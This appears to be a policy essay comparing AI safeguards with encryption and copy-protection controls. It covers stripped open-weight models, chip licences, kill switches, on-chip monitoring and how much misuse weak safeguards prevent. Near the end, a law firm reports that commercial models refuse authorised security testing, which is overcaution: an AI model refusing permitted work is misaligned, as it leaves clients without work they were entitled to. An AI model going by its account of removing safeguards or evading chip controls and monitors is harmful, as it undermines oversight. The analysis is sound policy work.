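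| Orders to Apple | Yes, by Apple's own account in 2016 | British customers lost an optional protection | People who keep their backups at home | The FBI dropped its case; a British tribunal will rule in 2027 |
| Scanning of private messages | For known images, yes; for new ones, with many errors | Unknown, because the large encrypted services never adopted it | Researchers who forged image fingerprints | Apple and the EU Council retreated; Britain has not used its power |
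| Experiments with lasting safeguards | Partly; filtering training data works best | No new way into users' data | Researchers, with about $100 of computing | No law requires them by name |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Partly; hacking score cut from 90.5% to 81.0% | No new way into users' data | Nobody needed to | Moonshot published both models |
| AI laws and bills | Safety plans and tests, yes; permanent safeguards, no | Depends on the measure | Foreign developers and people who already have copies | California and the EU regulate process; Congress is still debating |

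The wiretap law has lasted longest, and it regulates equipment that phone companies keep in their own buildings. The government abandoned Clipper and the export limits, which were meant to control devices and programs in users' hands. Britain's order to Apple is a mixed case, because Apple could withdraw its stronger protection from new customers but not from those who already held their own keys.

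Who holds the regulated technology matters more than whether the law concerns encryption. A closed AI model stays on its developer's computers, much like a telephone switch stays with the phone company, while users hold their own copies of a published model, as they do with PGP.

### Who makes the comparison

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with cryptography, noting that both run on general-purpose computers, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that governments might apply the same controls to AI by default, and warned that export limits on cryptography were an example of poor regulation.

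By 2026 the comparison had become a common argument against restricting AI models. Coin Center argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen a phone with the government's key in it, and calls safety rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire". Corgea, a software security company, says that attackers would never have applied for an export licence. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand* (2026) cites copy protection as another failed attempt to contain software.

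Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, prefers a comparison with Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned. Universities could get its source code only under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. By about 1995 the free system Linux had become a credible replacement, so there was little point in guarding the Unix source code.

Many of these writers were reacting to the government's shutdown of Claude Fable 5, but that case fits their argument poorly because Fable was a closed model. Corgea concedes that a restriction on a closed model is easier to enforce than one on encryption ever was. The comparison with encryption works much better for models whose weights have been published.

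In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger rejects the comparison for leading models. Governments couldn't control encryption because it is mathematics, which is free to reproduce, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips wired together in one place. Governments can count chips and block their sale. But Gretzinger accepts that finished weights can go anywhere a file can go. Gomes thinks weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" and wants governments to regulate chips for that reason.

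Neither side thinks a government can recall a published model. They disagree about what governments can do before release and whether safeguards have any value after release.

### Copies and substitutes

People share AI models with their refusals removed, much as Blaze expected them to share patches for Clipper. Even a very large model is not hard to move. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes take this long to download over a 100-megabit connection:

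1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 10⁸ bits per second = 112,000 seconds ≈ 31 hours

Evasion is easier with AI in one respect, because a person can use a model stripped of its safeguards without anyone else having it. Encryption is useful only if the person at the other end has compatible software, which is why Denning thought criminals might use escrowed phones to talk to people who didn't. But running a stripped model requires a computer that can handle it, while PGP ran on any PC.

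In both cases, customers can also turn to foreign substitutes. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the order against Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. That figure overstates their share of the whole market because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still shows that customers who can easily switch often do.

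However, substitutes come from fewer countries in AI than they did in encryption. By 1999, foreign encryption products came from 35 countries, too many for any agreement between governments to cover. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on models built elsewhere, reports that the fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments would be hard to reach, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

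Critics also say that lawmakers demand technology nobody has. Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act does this, and so did the American plan for software key escrow. The wiretap law was an exception among the encryption cases, because phone companies already knew how to tap a call. Lawmakers have mostly been more careful with AI since California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the laws that have passed mainly require plans and reports.

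### What it costs to make a leading model

Philip Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, but nobody can train a leading AI model alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and if recent trends continue, the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers can give their labour to an open-source program, but somebody also has to pay for the expensive hardware and energy that training requires.

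People who download a model also cannot easily build the next one from it. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) contrasts this with open-source software, where Apple could build the foundation of macOS from other people's published source code. No outside engineer could have turned Meta's Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data. Someone who strips the safeguards from today's model still has to wait for a developer to publish a better one.

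This gives governments a real advantage they lacked with encryption. They can find the few companies able to train such models and make demands before each release. But the advantage wears off for any given level of ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. For a model that cost $200 million to train, better methods alone would reduce the cost of matching it to

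after two years: $200 million × 2^(−24/8) = $25 million

after four years: $200 million × 2^(−48/8) ≈ $3 million

Many more companies, and some criminal groups, could afford $3 million than $200 million.

Chip controls are supposed to preserve the advantage. Gretzinger thinks they work, while the Lawfare article says that three years of tightening them failed to open a lasting gap with China. The UK AI Security Institute's figures put the best open-weight models only months behind closed ones at hacking. These figures can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, but they do suggest that a country relying on chip controls should not plan on a lead of several years.

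### Which AI safeguards create a secret worth stealing

The main security objection to key escrow, that a thief could use the stored keys against everyone, doesn't apply to a model trained on filtered data. If a developer leaves virology out of the training data, no key can restore it, and there is no custodian who could be bribed to hand one over. Trained refusals don't create a key either. Someone who removes them gets a model that complies with more requests, but not access to other people's data.

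Some other proposals for controlling AI would create a secret that could be stolen, as encryption access mandates do. Gomes proposes that new chips carry operating licences, which they could check offline but their owners would have to renew. If the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop. Chips would also send periodic compliance reports. This could reach people who run a model with its safeguards removed on new hardware, which no duty on publishers can do. But whoever holds the key that signs the licences could also disable computers in hospitals and banks, and a thief with a copy of the key could license machines that the rules were meant to stop.

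Gomes recognises the danger and cites researchers who expect governments to use such controls for surveillance or against their opponents. One remedy is to make a chip obey an instruction only if several parties have signed it, like the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person to open. Clipper's designers had a similar idea when they split each key between two agencies. Requiring several signatures would work better for emergency shutdowns than for licences. Shutdowns should be rare, so each party could keep its key in a safe. Licences would need constant renewal, and critics of Ray Ozzie's phone-unlocking design objected to that kind of routine use of a master key.

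Monitoring raises similar problems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers chips that inspect the computations they run for signs of misuse. The chips would do the monitoring that publishers of open weights can't do themselves. But the paper calls the mechanism "a government-mandated security vulnerability" at the least, and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI work on those chips. Logging people's requests in software would be simpler, but the logs would contain whatever patients, lawyers and companies had typed. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes the same point about AI assistants that read encrypted messages, since access to private data granted for a good purpose can also be used to track people.

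A remote off switch can do damage even if nobody steals it. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares it with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The American government seems aware of the parallel. According to a Reuters report cited by Coin Center, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling diplomats to play down foreign fears of AI kill switches.

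Special versions of a model for trusted users also need guarding. When the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Galligan argued in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* that a version without those limits would itself be a backdoor, which others could steal or demand. The comparison is only partly right. A stolen copy would help the thief misuse the model, but unlike a stolen escrow key, it wouldn't open other customers' conversations. The same goes for a company that publishes a filtered model and keeps the full one for approved laboratories. It has to protect the full model, just as every company with a closed model does.

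### How much a weak safeguard prevents

A safeguard that some people can remove may still be worth having. A rough way to estimate its effect is

share of misuse prevented = D × (1 − S)

D is the share of would-be misusers who give up because removing the safeguard takes too much effort. S is the share who can get an equally capable model that never had the safeguard. With made-up numbers, the formula gives

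safeguard hard to remove, few substitutes: 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 72%

a stripped copy circulates: 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 9%

substitutes become common too: 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 3%

D falls so sharply because downloading a stripped copy takes almost no effort. A few people will still be put off by its size or never hear that it exists.

The formula assumes that effort and access to substitutes are unrelated. In practice, people with too little skill to remove a model's safeguard may also be the least likely to find a substitute, which would make the safeguard somewhat more effective. The true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 80% in the first example and from zero to 10% in the last, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

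It also counts every misuser equally. If a safeguard stops 72 of 100 misusers, the 28 it misses probably include the most capable ones. That is tolerable for harassment or petty fraud, where total harm depends on how many people take part. With biological weapons, one of the 28 could do more damage than the other 99 combined.

S accounts for marginal risk. DeepSeek's downloadable model had already outscored K3.1 Pro on the hacking tasks Moonshot used to test it, so S was close to 1 for anyone with the hardware to run DeepSeek's model. Removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro could therefore prevent very little, however well the removal worked. In biology, S may still be low, judging by OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in 2025, although newer open-weight models may have raised it.

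A safeguard therefore does the most good in the first published model to reach a dangerous level of capability, before an equally capable model is available without one. Publishing that first model also adds the most risk if the safeguard fails. Later developers can truthfully say that their own release changes little. But each unprotected release raises S for the next safeguard, so Bengio and colleagues' warning about a series of small risks applies.

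Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting, on the grounds that a hacking disaster or small biological attack will probably make governments act long before anything worse happens. It notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, but acknowledges that AI could improve so fast that no small attack comes first. Even if a smaller disaster does come first, a government can respond by stopping new releases, but the model that caused the disaster will still be available, so any safeguard the government then requires starts with a high S.

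Partial success helped the police too. Because few suspects encrypted their calls, wiretaps remained useful long after Clipper failed, and export limits kept many ordinary users on weak encryption for most of the 1990s. But a weakened product gave everyone who used it less protection, whether or not the police caught anyone, while most people who use a filtered model will never miss what it lacks.

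### Copy protection

Copy protection is a closer precedent for safeguards in open-weight models than a wiretap is. It is meant to stop customers from doing something with a file they already have, and no investigator needs access. For instance, a DVD player has to contain the keys that unscramble the disc, so anyone who extracts them can write a program that copies films.

Four Microsoft employees argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2003) that such systems fail because some users, possibly experts, will defeat any copy protection, others will want the unprotected copies, and fast connections will deliver them. They expected setbacks for file sharing but thought that nobody would be able to end it.

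Games publishers have nevertheless found copy protection worth paying for. William Volckmann studied 86 PC games protected by Denuvo, using the unpredictable timing of cracks to estimate their effect on sales. A game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less than it would have with the protection intact, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). A crack after six weeks reduced revenue by 5%, and one after twelve weeks had almost no effect. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with little loss, as heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports.

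The same reasoning can be applied to a model. Suppose that an equally capable unprotected model will appear 26 weeks after release, that the safeguard prevents 72% of misuse until somebody posts a stripped copy, and that it prevents 9% after that. If would-be misusers turn up at a steady rate, the average over the 26 weeks is

stripped after 1 week: (1 × 72% + 25 × 9%) / 26 ≈ 11%

stripped after 13 weeks: (13 × 72% + 13 × 9%) / 26 ≈ 41%

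But misuse may not occur at a steady rate. A customer who wants to play a new game will often pay rather than wait three months, whereas a patient attacker can wait. The delay then helps only if other people use the time to prepare. A safeguard that lasts thirteen weeks could do real good against hacking, because that is enough time to repair many software flaws, but it is far too little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

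To make up for weak copy protection, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids Americans to bypass it or distribute tools for doing so. Congress could pass a similar law against removing safeguards from AI models and sharing the modified models, and the ruling that upheld the ban on the DVD program would help defend it in court. Hugging Face would then have to take down thousands of models. If that raised D from 0.1 to 0.3 while S stayed at 0.1, the share of misuse prevented would rise from 9% to 27%.

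The legal scholar Seltzer argues that the copyright law constrains legitimate companies but does little to restrain pirates. Banning a key has often made people spread it more eagerly. In 2007, when the film industry demanded that websites remove a 32-digit key for high-definition discs, thousands of people posted it and some printed it on T-shirts.

Seltzer also describes a flaw that Congress should not repeat. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from the ban on bypassing protection, but not from the ban on distributing tools for doing so. In 2010, phone owners got permission to unlock their phones, but nobody could legally offer them the software or unlock the phones for them. Under the same rule for AI, a safety researcher with an exemption could remove a model's safeguards in private but could not send a colleague the method. If that rule had already been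 in force, researchers would have had trouble sharing what they have learned about how refusals work.

Copy protection has sometimes harmed customers' security as well. In 2005, some Sony BMG music CDs installed software that hid itself on customers' computers, and virus writers used it to hide their own programs. Filtering training data installs no software on users' computers, so the Sony case would matter more for developers who add monitoring software to a published model.

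### Lost uses and false assurance

Even a safeguard that creates no security hole keeps honest users from doing some legitimate work. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm that also works in security, reports in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that commercial models regularly refuse to attack a client's systems as a test, reproduce a known flaw or analyse a live attacker's tools, even if the client has agreed in writing. The firm says that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do this work. Hugging Face found the same in July when it investigated an attack on itself.

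Stout argues that $200-a-month subscriptions to closed models are too expensive a way to protect billions of devices, while small local models could check email for phishing or read system logs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. A safeguard that removed security knowledge from every published model would make such tools worse.

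Honest users may even lose more than attackers. A hospital's lawyers will probably forbid it to run a stripped model from an anonymous source, while criminals face no such restriction. D in the formula is therefore higher among defenders, so once a stripped copy circulates, the safeguard could block a larger share of useful work than of misuse. This objection is strongest for hacking, where both sides need the same skills. It is much weaker for the few biological topics that most doctors never ask about, although vaccine researchers would still need another source.

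A safeguard can also make people feel safer than they are. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) tells companies not to treat export controls or one vendor's guardrails as a sign that attackers have become weaker. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, Moonshot could truthfully say that it had removed cyberattack material, but the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. A security manager who knew only about the removal might put off urgent repairs.

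Official approval could make this worse if the regulator tested a model only with its refusals intact. Customers who later weakened the refusals by accident would still have the certificate, much as Netscape's foreign customers had a nominal 128-bit key.

Mishcon de Reya recommends a habit from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and make the cipher secure anyway. A company planning its defences can likewise assume that attackers have a capable model with no safeguards. This works for software, which the company can test and repair in advance. It is less useful to a health ministry, which can't vaccinate people against a virus that nobody has made yet.
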